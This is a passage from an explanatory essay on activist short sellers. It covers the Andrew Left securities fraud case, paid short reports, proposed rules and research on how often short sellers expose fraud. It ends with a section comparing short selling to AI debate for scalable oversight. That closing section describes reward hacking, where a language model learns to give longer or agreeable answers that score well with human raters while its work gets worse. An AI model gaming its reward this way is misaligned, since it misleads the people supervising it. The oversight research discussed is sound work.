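Carson Block, whose firm Muddy Waters publishes short reports, accuses Mitts of misrepresentations in a rebuttal, *Distorting the Shorts* (2022). He argues that Mitts's own data show that readers largely judged the pseudonymous articles to be correct. Block makes his living from short reports, but Mitts's inference does have gaps. Mitts concedes that he can't identify who was trading, though he thinks few people could have made the trades. An honest short seller with little money would also buy put options before publishing. And a recovery in the price doesn't prove that the article was false, since the price may have risen because short sellers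 were buying back their shares.

Short sellers can also have honest reasons to use pseudonyms, given what happened to Wirecard's critics after the authorities learned who they were. The data do support the narrower claim that investors should trust an anonymous attack less than a signed one.

In July 2018, someone writing as Rota Fortunae on Seeking Alpha questioned the solvency of Farmland Partners, an American company that owns farms, and its shares fell 39% in a day. Mitts approached the company the following month, according to a 2022 Reuters profile in The Japan Times, in which he said that he wanted to be objective and was not opposed to short selling. Farmland Partners sued Rota Fortunae, who turned out to be a Texan named Quinton Mathews. In 2021 he admitted that the article contained false claims and agreed to pay the company more than he had made from the attack, but this came three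 years too late for investors who had sold on the day of the article.

### Who pays for a short report

Some research would be unprofitable for a small short seller betting her own money but can be profitable for a fund with $5 million to bet. If the shares fall 20%, the fund makes $1 million and can give her a quarter of it for her research. The public also gets a report that nobody would otherwise have written. The hedge fund Sabrepoint was paying Mathews for research when he published an article attacking Farmland Partners, though it denied any involvement in the article.

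In June 2024 the SEC settled a case against two related firms that run the Anson funds, one in Texas and one in Toronto. The funds had worked with publishers of short reports and paid them a share of the trading profits. The firms' disclosures to investors described the short selling but not this arrangement. The Toronto firm also recorded payments to a third party as research fees, though the third party had done no research and the money was for a publisher. The firms paid $2.25 million without admitting or denying the findings.

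The SEC punished the firms for misleading their own clients and keeping false books. The case did not cover shareholders in the target companies, who might also have wanted to know about the arrangement. The SEC did not treat paying for a short report and trading ahead of it as illegal. The Indian regulator's case against Hindenburg goes further, because it treats trading on an advance copy of the report as an offence in itself.

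American prosecutors described a similar arrangement in their case against Andrew Left, who published short reports as Citron Research. According to the Justice Department's *First Superseding Indictment* (2026), an unnamed hedge fund made more than $3.8 million by trading around his attacks on two companies, Namaste Technologies and India Globalization Capital. Left allegedly received more than $1.1 million of this, about 30%, through a middleman whom he billed for consulting he had not done. One invoice covered work up to the nonexistent date of 31 June.

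When the fund agreed to pay Left for negative publicity about Namaste, it was also taking part in an offering of the company's shares. It would profit if the price dropped, whether or not Left's criticism was fair.

In August 2019 Harry Markopolos, who had warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff's fraud, accused General Electric of hiding losses. He disclosed that a hedge fund would give him part of its profits. Left bought General Electric shares and published a rebuttal, saying that no credible short seller would accept such a deal and that nobody had ever paid Citron to publish. Prosecutors say that by then he had received more than $1 million from each of two funds, which would mean he was hiding a conflict of interest of his own.

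### The case against Andrew Left

Left became well known for a report accusing the drug company Valeant of accounting irregularities, an accusation that later events supported. In 2016, a Hong Kong tribunal found that his 2012 report on the Chinese property developer Evergrande contained false or misleading information. It banned him from the city's markets for five years and made him give up his profit. Evergrande defaulted on its debts in 2021.

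In July 2024 prosecutors charged the short seller Andrew Left with one count of running a securities fraud scheme, 17 counts of securities fraud and one of lying to investigators (WTOP News, *Short seller Andrew Left convicted of securities fraud*, 2026). The SEC filed a civil suit covering 23 companies (NBC Bay Area). By the time of the trial in Los Angeles, 17 counts remained, one for the scheme and 16 about particular posts. On 1 June 2026 the jury convicted him on 13 and acquitted him on four.

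The table lists the trades as prosecutors described them, and the verdicts come from Stocktwits' *The Short Seller Who Took On GameStop Just Got Convicted Of Fraud*.

| Company | What Left posted | What he did next | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cronos, 30 August 2018 | Possible fraud, worth $3.50 (price: $11.50) | Began buying back after 24 minutes and had closed over 60% of his bet by the end of the day | Guilty |
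| Tesla, 23 October 2018 | Citron was betting on a rise "for this quarter" | Placed an order to sell within a minute and had sold 81% by the end of the next day | Guilty |
| Nvidia, 20 November 2018 | Citron was buying, and $165 would come before $120 (price: $144) | Sold everything in under two hours, at $150 to $153 | Guilty |
| Roku, 8 January 2019 | "Uninvestable" (price: $41) | Placed orders to get out within two minutes and was out after 82 | Guilty |
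| Beyond Meat, 17 May 2019 | Would go back to $65 (price: about $86) | Closed 98% of his bet within 13 minutes | Not guilty |
| American Airlines, 5 June 2020 | "Back to $10" (price: about $20) | Closed his whole bet within 43 minutes | Guilty |

The method also works for bets that a stock will rise, as in the Tesla and Nvidia trades. The Tesla trade made about $6.6 million, by far the largest profit of the six.

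The jurors gave no reasons for their verdicts. The speed of Left's trades doesn't explain them on its own, because he exited his Beyond Meat position faster than almost any other. The wording of his posts doesn't explain them either. He had announced a position in Tesla and Nvidia but not in Roku or American Airlines.

Left's private messages did him a lot of damage. On the morning of the Nvidia post, he asked a portfolio manager whether he wanted to make some "fast money" and told him to assemble a case for the shares from other analysts' notes. Left had apparently chosen the trade before he had an argument for it. After the Cronos report, he wrote that trading against small investors was like taking "candy from a baby". After closing his Roku bet, he told an investor that it had been a great set-up for a trade. He then deleted the Roku post and wrote that Citron was watching the company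 "from the side", without mentioning that he had made at least $700,000 that morning.

### "There were no false statements"

Left testified, which defendants rarely do. He said that his posts reflected his real beliefs and that no law specified how long he had to hold a position (The Irish Times, *Short seller Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud*, 2026). After the verdict, he wrote that nobody had said he lied and that there were no false statements (The Standard, *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud*).

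Andrew Left has a point about the companies. The law firm Fenwick, which advises companies that short sellers attack, accepts in *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) that the government's case did not rest on his reports being untrue, and that regulators later pursued some of the companies he had targeted. His Nvidia forecast also came true. The shares fell to about $124 that December and passed $165 the following March.

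A short seller can also buy back a share at $10 without contradicting her belief that it is worth $3.50. She may think the rest of the fall will take too long, or that her money is more useful elsewhere.

This defence doesn't work as well for what Left said about his own trades. On the evening of the Cronos report, a CNBC presenter asked whether he was still as short as he had been that morning. Left said he had closed only a "small size" of the bet, but by the prosecutors' figures he had closed more than 60%. The defence is also weaker for orders he placed in advance. Four minutes before he posted a $60 target for the electric-vehicle company XL Fleet, he placed an order to sell shares at $27.50, so he could not say that he had changed his mind after posting the target.

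Prosecutors argued that Left told half-truths. A person who says nothing about her trading has no general duty to disclose it, but if she announces that she is buying, she can mislead people by leaving out that she has already arranged to sell. The government called this scalping, which means recommending a share and then trading against the recommendation. The Supreme Court decided in 1963 that investment advisers must disclose scalping to their clients. Left's readers were not his clients, so prosecutors relied on a 2023 ruling against a trader who had promoted tiny companies on Twitter.

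Left argued that people who bought shares after reading his posts got the shares they had paid for, so he had deprived them only of information, which is not property. He also argued that making commentators disclose their plans is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. The trial judge rejected these arguments, and Left will probably raise them again on appeal.

Institutional Investor's *Andrew Left’s Fraud Conviction Raises New Risks* reports a calculation by the financial site Sherwood that someone who followed every recommendation in the indictment and kept the positions until Left was charged would have earned 318% before borrow fees. This return is weaker evidence of Left's judgement than it seems, because Nvidia's shares rose about thirtyfold in that time, so a single recommendation to buy must account for much of the gain. It also doesn't help the people who traded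 on his posts within the hour, who were the ones he was selling to or buying from.

The Justice Department put Left's profits at more than $21 million. He faces up to 25 years in prison. His sentencing has been moved from 31 August to 8 December, and his request for a new trial is due to be heard a week before the new date. Law Street Media's *When Wall Street's Watchdogs Become the Suspects* explains the grounds for that request. Daniel Bachus, the finance chief of Grand Canyon Education, testified that Left's reports on the company contained false statements. In August the company disclosed that the authorities were investigating trades in its shares, and it put Bachus on leave. Nobody has publicly accused Bachus of wrongdoing. Left's lawyers say that Bachus was the only witness who tied Left to outright falsehoods, and that jurors would have trusted him less if they had known about the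 investigation.

Even if that is true, none of the 16 counts about particular posts concerns Grand Canyon. Bachus's evidence mattered mainly to the scheme count, and it's hard to see how his credibility could have changed the verdict on Roku.

### "May" and "will"

Left's reports carried a disclaimer that he might trade at any time. Edwin Dorsey, a newsletter publisher who attended most of the trial, says prosecutors objected that Left wrote he "may" trade when he knew that he would. Jurors asked for more information about the disclaimer during the trial, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*.

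Other short sellers began rewriting the warnings in their research soon after Andrew Left was charged. Muddy Waters used to say that it intended to start closing "a substantial majority" of its position on publication, and it has added "possibly all". Kerrisdale Capital told readers to assume that it had shorted "lots and lots" of shares just before publishing and would buy lots and lots just afterwards. Hindenburg also changed its warnings (BNN Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Case Spooks Short Sellers to Add Research Warnings* (2024)).

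Block calls his new wording the "Left Disclosure", as a mild protest. He objects to the judge letting jurors consider whether Left should have disclosed his plans to close his positions. Block traces that idea to a Supreme Court decision about Omnicare, which dealt with what companies leave out when they register shares for sale, whereas Left was not selling shares in his own company.

Dorsey thinks it unjust that one man may go to prison for a practice that everybody else can continue by updating the warning in their reports. But someone who has read Kerrisdale's warning can't reasonably take its bet as a sign of lasting confidence. The same warning appears on every report, though, so readers can't use it to tell a short seller who plans to hold for two years from one who plans to exit within hours.

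### Rules that would make it harder

No American rule specifies how long a short seller must keep her position after publishing. Institutional Investor's *Accused Short Seller Andrew Left Fights Back* describes a petition in which Left asked the SEC to say how long a commentator must wait before trading and whether a disclaimer protects her. Companies and academics also want clearer rules, but usually stricter ones.

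**Disclosing exits.** In 2020 a group of law professors that included Mitts asked the SEC to make short sellers correct a published position once it is out of date, and to treat it as fraud if they hide a plan to close the position right after publishing. An honest short seller could still profit under these rules. If a warning about her exit halved the persuasive effect of the report in the earlier example, her expected profit would fall from about $280,000 to about $145,000. A short seller with a weak report would lose more, because her report persuades readers mainly through their faith in her bet.

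If a short seller had to announce every trade as it happened, other traders would know how many shares she still had to buy and could push up the price. Requiring notice only after she has finished buying would avoid that.

If short sellers had to hold their positions for, say, ten trading days after publishing a report, the company would have time to answer, and false reports would tend to lose money. The borrow fee would be bearable, since even at 50% a year, two weeks on a million dollars of shares costs about $19,000. But the risk of a squeeze would be too high, because everyone would know when the short sellers were allowed to buy. The rule would hurt small short sellers most. It would also need to cover the funds that pay them, or a fund could close its own position at once while the short seller waited.

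A ten-day holding period would stop a hoax like Jakob's, but Wirecard denied its critics' accusations for years. Such a rule helps only against falsehoods that a company can disprove quickly.

In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that requires investment managers to report large short positions every month. The usual threshold is a monthly average of $10 million or 2.5% of the company's shares. The SEC would then publish a total for each company without naming the managers. In August 2025 a federal appeals court sent the rule back because the SEC had not considered the combined cost of this rule and a related one on share lending. The court left the rule in place, but the SEC has since postponed the first reports until 2028.

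The rule would have missed Left in any case. His Cronos bet peaked at about $11 million, part of it in options, which the rule doesn't count, and it lasted only hours. Regulators would learn more about large funds that hold positions for months, but those aren't the funds people accuse of short and distort.

The SEC's rule shouldn't discourage much research, because the SEC would publish no names. The European rules, which name short sellers once their positions reach 0.5% of a company's shares, probably do. Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic studied confidential German filings and found that many short sellers stop just below the threshold, so they bet less than they otherwise would.

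**Holding websites responsible.** Mitts would still allow pseudonyms, but in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Short and Distort* (2018) he suggests that regulators hold sites such as Seeking Alpha accountable for tolerating repeat manipulators, because the sites can link a new pseudonym to an old one. A site can do this without revealing the author to the company. But if it risks a penalty for each bad article and earns little from each good one, its safest policy is to reject all anonymous criticism.

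Short sellers could be required to disclose, as Markopolos did, whether anyone paid for a report or saw it early. Unlike a standard warning, this would tell readers something specific to that report. It would also show a company that wants to sue its critics which of them has money. Some funds would probably stop paying for reports rather than risk a lawsuit like Fairfax's, which lasted twelve years.

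It is too early to say how much research the Left verdict has deterred. Some investors told Institutional Investor they will wait for the appeal before deciding whether to keep money with activist short sellers. Accounting Today's *Fraud verdict deals blow to short sellers' dwindling ranks* lists several short sellers who have given up. But in 2023, before anyone had charged Left, Jim Chanos announced that he was closing his funds, and Hindenburg shut down more than a year before the verdict.

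## How often short sellers are right and what they add

Other investors lose out when activist short sellers give up only if those short sellers were finding frauds that others would have missed or found later. Famous cases can't settle this, because people remember that Jim Chanos was right about Enron, but nobody keeps a list of the honest companies that short sellers suspected and then quietly stopped betting against. Most researchers have instead collected large numbers of frauds and looked back at what short sellers were doing at the time.

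### Do short sellers see fraud early?

In *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (2010), Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou studied several hundred American companies that the SEC had disciplined for misstating their accounts, to find out whether short sellers had bet against them before the public learned of the misstatements.

Short interest alone doesn't show whether short sellers are right about a company, because some kinds of company always attract more short selling than others. Karpoff and Lou therefore used abnormal short interest, which is a company's short interest minus the level expected from features such as its size, valuation and recent returns. If short sellers have sold short 5% of a company's shares and 2% would be normal for similar companies, its abnormal short interest is 3 percentage points.

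On average, short interest rose steadily over the 19 months before a company's misconduct became public, and it rose more when the misconduct was serious. So at least some short sellers were acting on good information long before the news came out. Chanos started betting against Enron 11 months before the press reports on its partnerships, and Rocker started betting against Lernout & Hauspie about two years before the Wall Street Journal phoned its Korean customers.

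Being 19 months early is expensive. In the earlier example of a $1 million short position that gains $800,000, a borrow fee of 5% a year costs about $79,000 over 19 months, and a fee of 50% a year costs about $790,000, nearly the whole gain.

Karpoff and Lou also found that frauds came to light faster when short sellers had bet more heavily against the company. Short sellers may have sped up discovery by tipping off journalists and regulators. But a clumsy fraud would produce the same pattern without their help. If a company's biggest customer is an empty office, short sellers and the SEC will probably both notice early, even if they work independently.

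Part of the benefit to other investors also comes from short selling's effect on inflated prices. Suppose false accounts would push a share worth $50 up to $60, but short selling holds it at $57. Someone who buys it then loses $7 instead of $10 when the truth comes out, even if she has never heard of the short sellers. Karpoff and Lou found that short selling reduced this kind of inflation at companies that misstated their earnings.

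The study's main weakness is that it includes only companies that got caught. It shows that short sellers tend to short companies that the SEC later punishes for fraud. It can't show how many heavily shorted companies are frauds, and it leaves out frauds that both short sellers and the SEC missed.

### Who brings a fraud to light?

A short seller who sees a fraud early may never expose it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to identify who started the chain of events that exposed each of 216 alleged frauds.

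"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" starts with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders brought against companies between 1996 and 2004. It keeps only American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and leaves out suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. It then draws on about 800 news articles for each remaining case. It credits the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, which published Jonathan Weil's article, and not to Sherron Watkins, the Enron executive whom the press called the whistleblower.

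In 74 cases, the company's own managers or directors revealed the problem. Somebody else revealed it in the other 142, and short sellers got the credit for only five of those. But short sellers have good reasons to hide their role, since companies sue them and ask the authorities to investigate them. Dyck and colleagues therefore reassigned a case to short sellers if the company's average short interest in the three months before the exposure was more than three standard deviations above the level of the year before.

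| Who exposed the fraud | Cases at first | Cases after the search for hidden short sellers | Share of those cases | Share when large frauds count for more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 26 | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 5 | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Stock analysts | 24 | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| The media | 22 | 20 | 13% | 23% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 20 | 13% | 9% |
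| Auditors | 16 | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| The SEC | 10 | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Customers, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 19 | 17 | 11% | 8% |

The last column weights each case by the fines and settlements that followed.

In ten of the 17 cases reassigned to short sellers, the company had seemed to reveal the fraud itself, and only two of the cases came from the media. A jump in short interest doesn't prove that a short seller tipped anyone off, because traders may have heard that bad news was coming. The test can also miss short sellers who built their positions more than a year earlier and then left them alone. But even if short sellers had secretly supplied all 20 stories still credited to the media, they would account for only 42 of the 152 frauds, or 28%.

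Short sellers have to find fraud from outside, while employees often come across it at work. Dyck and colleagues estimate that someone with inside access was about 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. This advantage largely disappeared when they gave more weight to large frauds, presumably because a large enough fraud is worth the cost of an outside investigation. This fits the earlier calculation that a short seller could not recover $100,000 of research costs from a small bet.

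Of the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or lost much of their responsibility. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where someone else outside management had exposed it. The risk of losing a client makes it tempting for an auditor to sign off on the accounts.

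Money seems to overcome some of this reluctance. An American law lets people who report fraud against the government keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers, which matters most in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those elsewhere, though the health care sample has only 17 cases. Those who won cases under the law collected an average of $46.7 million each. Paying insiders may therefore be a serious alternative to relying on short sellers, but only where someone inside the company knows about the fraud and isn't part of it.

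After Congress tightened the rules in 2002, the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%, while the share exposed by short sellers fell from 16% to 11%. The later figures come from just 38 cases, so the fall for short sellers could easily be chance.

Muddy Waters started in 2010 and Hindenburg in 2017, so the study predates the best-known activist short sellers. It also leaves out companies with less than $750 million in assets, and activists often attack companies far smaller than that. Short sellers' share of exposures could be higher today. The companies in the study had settled lawsuits, usually without admitting anything, so some of the 216 cases may have been mistakes rather than frauds.

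### How much fraud nobody finds

A study of exposed frauds can't include those that stayed hidden. Arthur Andersen's collapse gave the same three economists a way to estimate how many stay hidden. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American listed companies in 2001. After Enron failed, all of them had to find a new auditor, and journalists, investors and short sellers had a strong new reason to examine them. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) counts frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light after it, among Andersen's former clients and among other companies.

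Suppose a share f of companies commit fraud, and each fraud has a chance d of coming to light in normal times. Fraud then comes to light at a share f × d of companies with other auditors. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's old clients, it comes to light at a share f of them. Dividing f × d by f gives d. With invented numbers, if fraud comes to light at 2% of other companies and 6% of Andersen's old clients, d is one third.

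"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates that about a third of corporate frauds are detected. Its estimates range from 29% to 52%, depending on what counts as fraud, and its preferred figure is 33%, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%. From this it calculates that 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a range of 7% to 14%. "Fraud" here means an allegation that led to a settlement. About 41% of companies misstate their accounts in some way that goes beyond a clerical error.

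The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. If they committed fraud twice as often, the same numbers would mean that two thirds of frauds normally come to light, not one third. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for the years before the collapse, including later restatements and accounting patterns that often go with manipulation. Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse on any of them. They had more debt and included more utilities, but the result held up when the economists adjusted for these differences.

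The second assumption is that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud. It almost certainly didn't, so there was probably more hidden fraud than estimated. Investors also became more suspicious of companies that Andersen had never audited, which also lowers the estimate.

Short sellers could bet against all these companies throughout the late 1990s, yet on this estimate about two thirds of the frauds went unnoticed. Together, the two studies give a rough idea of how much short sellers contributed. Short sellers exposed 22 of the 216 known frauds, or about 10%. If those 216 were only a third of the total, short sellers exposed roughly 3% of all frauds at large companies. Crediting them with every fraud the media exposed as well raises this to about 6%. The two studies don't use identical samples, so these figures are only orders of magnitude.

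### What a short seller's suspicion is worth

Neither study measured how likely a company is to be cheating when short sellers are betting against it, which is what an investor who sees those bets wants to know. That likelihood depends on how common cheating is and how often short sellers suspect honest companies.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies cheat, and that short sellers flag 30% of the cheats and 2% of the honest companies. These figures are invented, though the 10% rate of cheating is close to the estimate that Dyck and colleagues made. The short sellers would flag 30 cheats and 18 honest companies, so 62.5% of the companies they flag would be cheats. They would miss the other 70 cheats.

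The result is sensitive to each assumption.

| Companies that cheat | Cheats that short sellers flag | Honest companies they flag | Flagged companies that cheat | Cheats they miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 62.5% | 70% |
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 40% | 70% |
| 3% | 30% | 2% | 32% | 70% |
| 10% | 60% | 2% | 77% | 40% |

There are so many honest companies that a small increase in how often short sellers wrongly suspect them greatly raises the share of flagged companies that are innocent. If short sellers wrongly suspect 5% of honest companies instead of 2%, most of the companies they flag are innocent.

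In the first row, a flag raises the chance that a company is cheating from 10% to 62.5%. That is ample reason to call a customer or question the auditor, but not enough to conclude that the company is cheating. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence. Of the 952 companies that short sellers leave alone, 70 (7.4%) are cheating, so the absence of a flag lowers the estimated risk by only about a quarter.

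Nobody knows the true rate for honest companies, because measuring it would require thoroughly checking thousands of them. High short interest would also be a much worse flag than this one, because much short selling has nothing to do with fraud.

### Counting what became of published reports

Published reports are a better test of how often short sellers are right than short interest is, because they contain specific accusations that later events can confirm or contradict. Activist short sellers like to point to their successes. When Nate Anderson closed Hindenburg, he wrote that regulators had charged nearly 100 people at least partly because of its work. Even if that is right, several of those people may have been charged in the same case. The figure also doesn't show how many of the people and companies Hindenburg accused faced no charges.

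A useful count of how often short sellers are right would list every report, including forgotten ones, and record whether a restatement, an enforcement case or a delisting followed. The campaigns that Ogorodniks and Sirbu collected come close to a full list, but their study, like Mitts's work on Seeking Alpha, measured whether prices recovered, not whether the accusations were true. Lamont's study of returns at companies that fought short sellers has the same limitation.

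Official outcomes have problems of their own, one of which is that they can take years. A researcher counting in 2019 would have put Zatarra's 2016 report on Wirecard among those that led nowhere, and a year later would have had to move it. Any count therefore makes recent reports look worse than they will turn out to be.

It is also hard to decide what counts as confirmation. Herbalife's settlement did not call the company a pyramid scheme, and Overstock's restatement may have had nothing to do with its critics' complaints, so a researcher would have to judge whether either one proved the critics right.

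Delisting is a poor measure of whether short sellers were right too, since companies can leave an exchange because someone buys them or because their share price falls too low. Counting investigations would reward reports for being alarming, because a report can itself prompt an investigation, as one did at Grifols, where the SEC investigated and took no action.

### Hindenburg and Super Micro

Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of servers for AI data centres, shows how much short sellers' measured accuracy depends on which outcome a researcher counts. In 2020 it paid a $17.5 million penalty after the SEC accused it of recording revenue too early and understating its expenses.

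On 27 August 2024 Hindenburg published a report alleging that Super Micro had rehired executives who had left during the earlier scandal, that its sales staff were again recording revenue too early, and that it had not fully disclosed its dealings with firms belonging to the chief executive's brothers. The report also accused the company of letting its products reach Russia in breach of American export rules.

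The shares fell by less than 3% that day. They fell 19% the next day, when Super Micro said it would file its annual report late, and by about a third on 30 October, when it disclosed that its auditor, EY, had resigned. EY's German firm had approved Wirecard's accounts for years. This time EY wrote that it could no longer rely on what Super Micro's managers and the board's audit committee told it, and that it did not want its name associated with the company's accounts.

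EY had first raised concerns with the audit committee in late July, a month before Hindenburg's report appeared, so the auditor had found reasons for doubt by itself. It kept them private, as auditors do. The report may have made EY more cautious, or it may have made no difference to EY's decision.

In December a special committee of Super Micro's board said it found no evidence of misconduct by managers and that EY's conclusions did not fit the facts. But it found lapses in how the company rehired some of the former executives, and it recommended a new finance chief. The committee worked for the company it was investigating, so its findings carry less weight than a regulator's would. In February 2025 Super Micro filed its overdue accounts. Its new auditor, BDO, approved the figures without a restatement but warned of serious weaknesses in internal controls.

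Hindenburg was partly right about the accounting. The rehiring had happened and the controls were poor, but the accusation that mattered most to the share price, that the revenue figures were unreliable, had not led to any correction by the time the new auditor signed. Researchers would count the report as a failure if they looked for restatements and as a success if they looked for auditor resignations.

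The bet itself probably did well if Hindenburg closed it in time. Adjusted for a later share split, Super Micro's share price fell from about $55 on the day of the report to about $18 in mid-November, but it had recovered most of that loss by the time the company filed its accounts.

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people, including Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to divert servers containing restricted chips to China. The company was not a defendant. Liaw was among the executives whose return Hindenburg had criticised, and the charges support its general view that Super Micro had brought back the wrong people. But they concern exports, so they are not evidence that the company misstated its revenue, and Hindenburg's main accusation about exports was about Russia.

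### Does the threat of short sellers deter fraud?

Short sellers might do most of their good by deterring managers from cheating. Counts of detected frauds would miss this effect, just as they miss the frauds that auditors prevent. To measure it, researchers need to compare similar companies that face different threats from short sellers, and the SEC unintentionally made that comparison possible.

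From 1938, American rules made it harder to sell short while a price was falling. Under the New York Stock Exchange's version, the uptick rule, a short seller could not sell below the last sale price, or at that price if the last change had been downward. If the last sale was at $28.05 and buyers were now offering $28, an ordinary seller could accept at once, but a short seller had to wait until somebody would pay $28.05.

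In July 2004 the SEC announced that it would suspend these restrictions for a third of the companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large and small American shares, and keep most of the restrictions for the rest. The trial ran from May 2005 to July 2007. Because the SEC chose the companies arbitrarily, any systematic difference between the two groups during the trial should have come from the rule change.

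*Short Selling and Earnings Management* (Fang, Huang and Karpoff, 2016) used discretionary accruals to compare how much the two groups seemed to manipulate their profits. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that it has not yet received in cash, and the discretionary part is what remains after a statistical model has allowed for ordinary business reasons. If a company reports $100 million of profit and has received $80 million of it in cash, its accruals are $20 million. If the model predicts $14 million for a company like it, the other $6 million may be a sign of manipulation, or just of something the model leaves out.

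During the trial, the discretionary accruals of the companies with looser rules fell. Narrowly beating profit targets, another common sign of manipulation, also became less common among them. Both measures returned to their old levels when the trial ended. These companies were also more likely to be caught for frauds they had begun before the trial. Fang and colleagues concluded that the prospect of short selling restrains managers and helps expose those who cheat.

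Black, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, doubt that such a small change could have done so much. By 2005 the rules delayed a short sale by minutes, which hardly matters to someone who plans to hold the position for a year. Venues handling around 40% of the trading in Nasdaq shares did not apply the restrictions. Black and his co-authors found no increase in short interest at the companies with looser rules, and no difference in their share returns before, during or after the trial.

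The remaining possibility is that managers cheated less because they feared more short selling, even if it never came. Black and colleagues could not test this directly, so they looked for signs that managers were worried. They searched the business press and read every comment letter that the SEC received about the trial and the later repeal of the rules, and found no opposition from managers. By contrast, managers complained loudly and appealed to Congress when accounting officials proposed in 1993 that companies treat employee stock options as an expense. Managers who were manipulating profits would have had a reason to keep quiet, but one would expect at least a few honest ones to object if they thought the change was dangerous.

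They then repeated the main tests from four well-known studies, including Fang and colleagues', with a larger sample that followed the SEC's own selection more closely. They found minimal support for the original results. Fang and colleagues had already published a defence of their results against an earlier version of this criticism, and the two sides still disagree about which companies belong in the sample and how to run the test. It is hard to put much weight on a finding that depends so heavily on these choices.

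Davidson Heath and his co-authors argue in *Reusing Natural Experiments* (2023) that researchers who reuse an experiment should demand stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Black and colleagues count more than 60 papers that credit the SEC's trial with indirect effects, on everything from research spending to workplace safety. If the trial had no indirect effects and researchers tested 1,000 possible ones, about 50 would look real by the usual standard, which allows one false alarm in 20 tests, and journals would be likely to publish those. Heath and colleagues conclude that many of the published results from the trial may be false. This objection is weaker against early papers, such as Fang, Huang and Karpoff's, than against later ones.

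It is also puzzling that accruals at the trial companies returned to their old level. In July 2007 the SEC lifted the restrictions for every company, so managers at the trial companies had as much to fear as before. If fear had restrained them, one might expect the other companies to start behaving like them, rather than the trial companies to revert. A defender of the fear explanation could reply that short sellers have limited money and pick the easiest targets, so the threat to each trial company shrank once all companies were equally easy to short.

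Short sellers could still deter fraud despite these results. The trial compared companies that were easy to short with companies that were very slightly harder to short, and managers in both groups knew that someone like Chanos could bet against them at any time. Bans on short selling are a much bigger change, but researchers have mostly used them to study prices and trading, and a company publishes at most one or two sets of accounts during a ban that lasts a few months.

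## Short sellers compared with debate between AI systems

An investor who reads a short report has to judge a company's accounts that she can't check herself. People who train AI systems have the same difficulty with some of the systems' answers, and it will get worse as the systems become more capable than their trainers. Debate, one proposed remedy, rewards a critic for discrediting a claim, as short selling does, but researchers can repeat it many times on questions whose answers they know.

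### Answers that the supervisor can't check

Developers train language models partly by showing people two answers, asking which is better, and rewarding the model for the kind of answer people prefer. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, depends on people recognising the better answer. If they can't, they may prefer the longer one or the one that agrees with them, and the model learns to produce such answers. Its score then rises while its work gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

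*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) explains how the problem gets harder in stages. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block. She can't demonstrate a robot's backflip, but she can tell whether it did one. She may not be able to tell whether a proof thousands of pages long is correct, because a mistake could be too subtle for her to see unless somebody pointed it out. If that objection were itself mistaken, somebody would have to point that out too, and so on.

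### The rules of a debate

Irving and colleagues give the job of objecting to a second AI system:

1. Both systems see the question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system told her the most true and useful things.
5. The winner gets a reward, and the loser loses the same amount.

A model learns to debate by playing against itself many times, as the program AlphaZero learned Go. After training, it can give its opening answer without a debate. Debate is therefore supposed to work mainly by deterrence, which is hard to measure for short sellers.

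The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar must keep its story consistent with everything the judge might check, while its opponent needs to find only one contradiction. If this is right, a system that plays to win does best by giving an answer nobody can refute, and the easiest such answer to find should be the true one. Irving and colleagues present the premise as something to test and expect that whether it holds will depend on the question and the judge.

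In the researchers' informal version of the game, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. One of them has to lie about which animal it is, and each may reveal a single pixel. If the honest player points out the cat's green eye, the liar might reply that it is a blade of grass. But then there should be more green just above or below it, and the honest player can reveal a pixel there. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie.

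Either system may choose any answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a false answer. Most later experiments assign them opposite sides, because researchers want to see what happens when one is wrong.

### How a dispute narrows to one step

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers, which are whole numbers greater than 1 with no divisors except 1 and themselves. There are six primes from 0 to 15 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose one system, the claimant, answers seven. It must then split its count between the lower and upper halves of the range. The other system, the critic, picks a half where the count is wrong, and the claimant has to split that half the same way.

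| Range in dispute | Claimed number of primes | True number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

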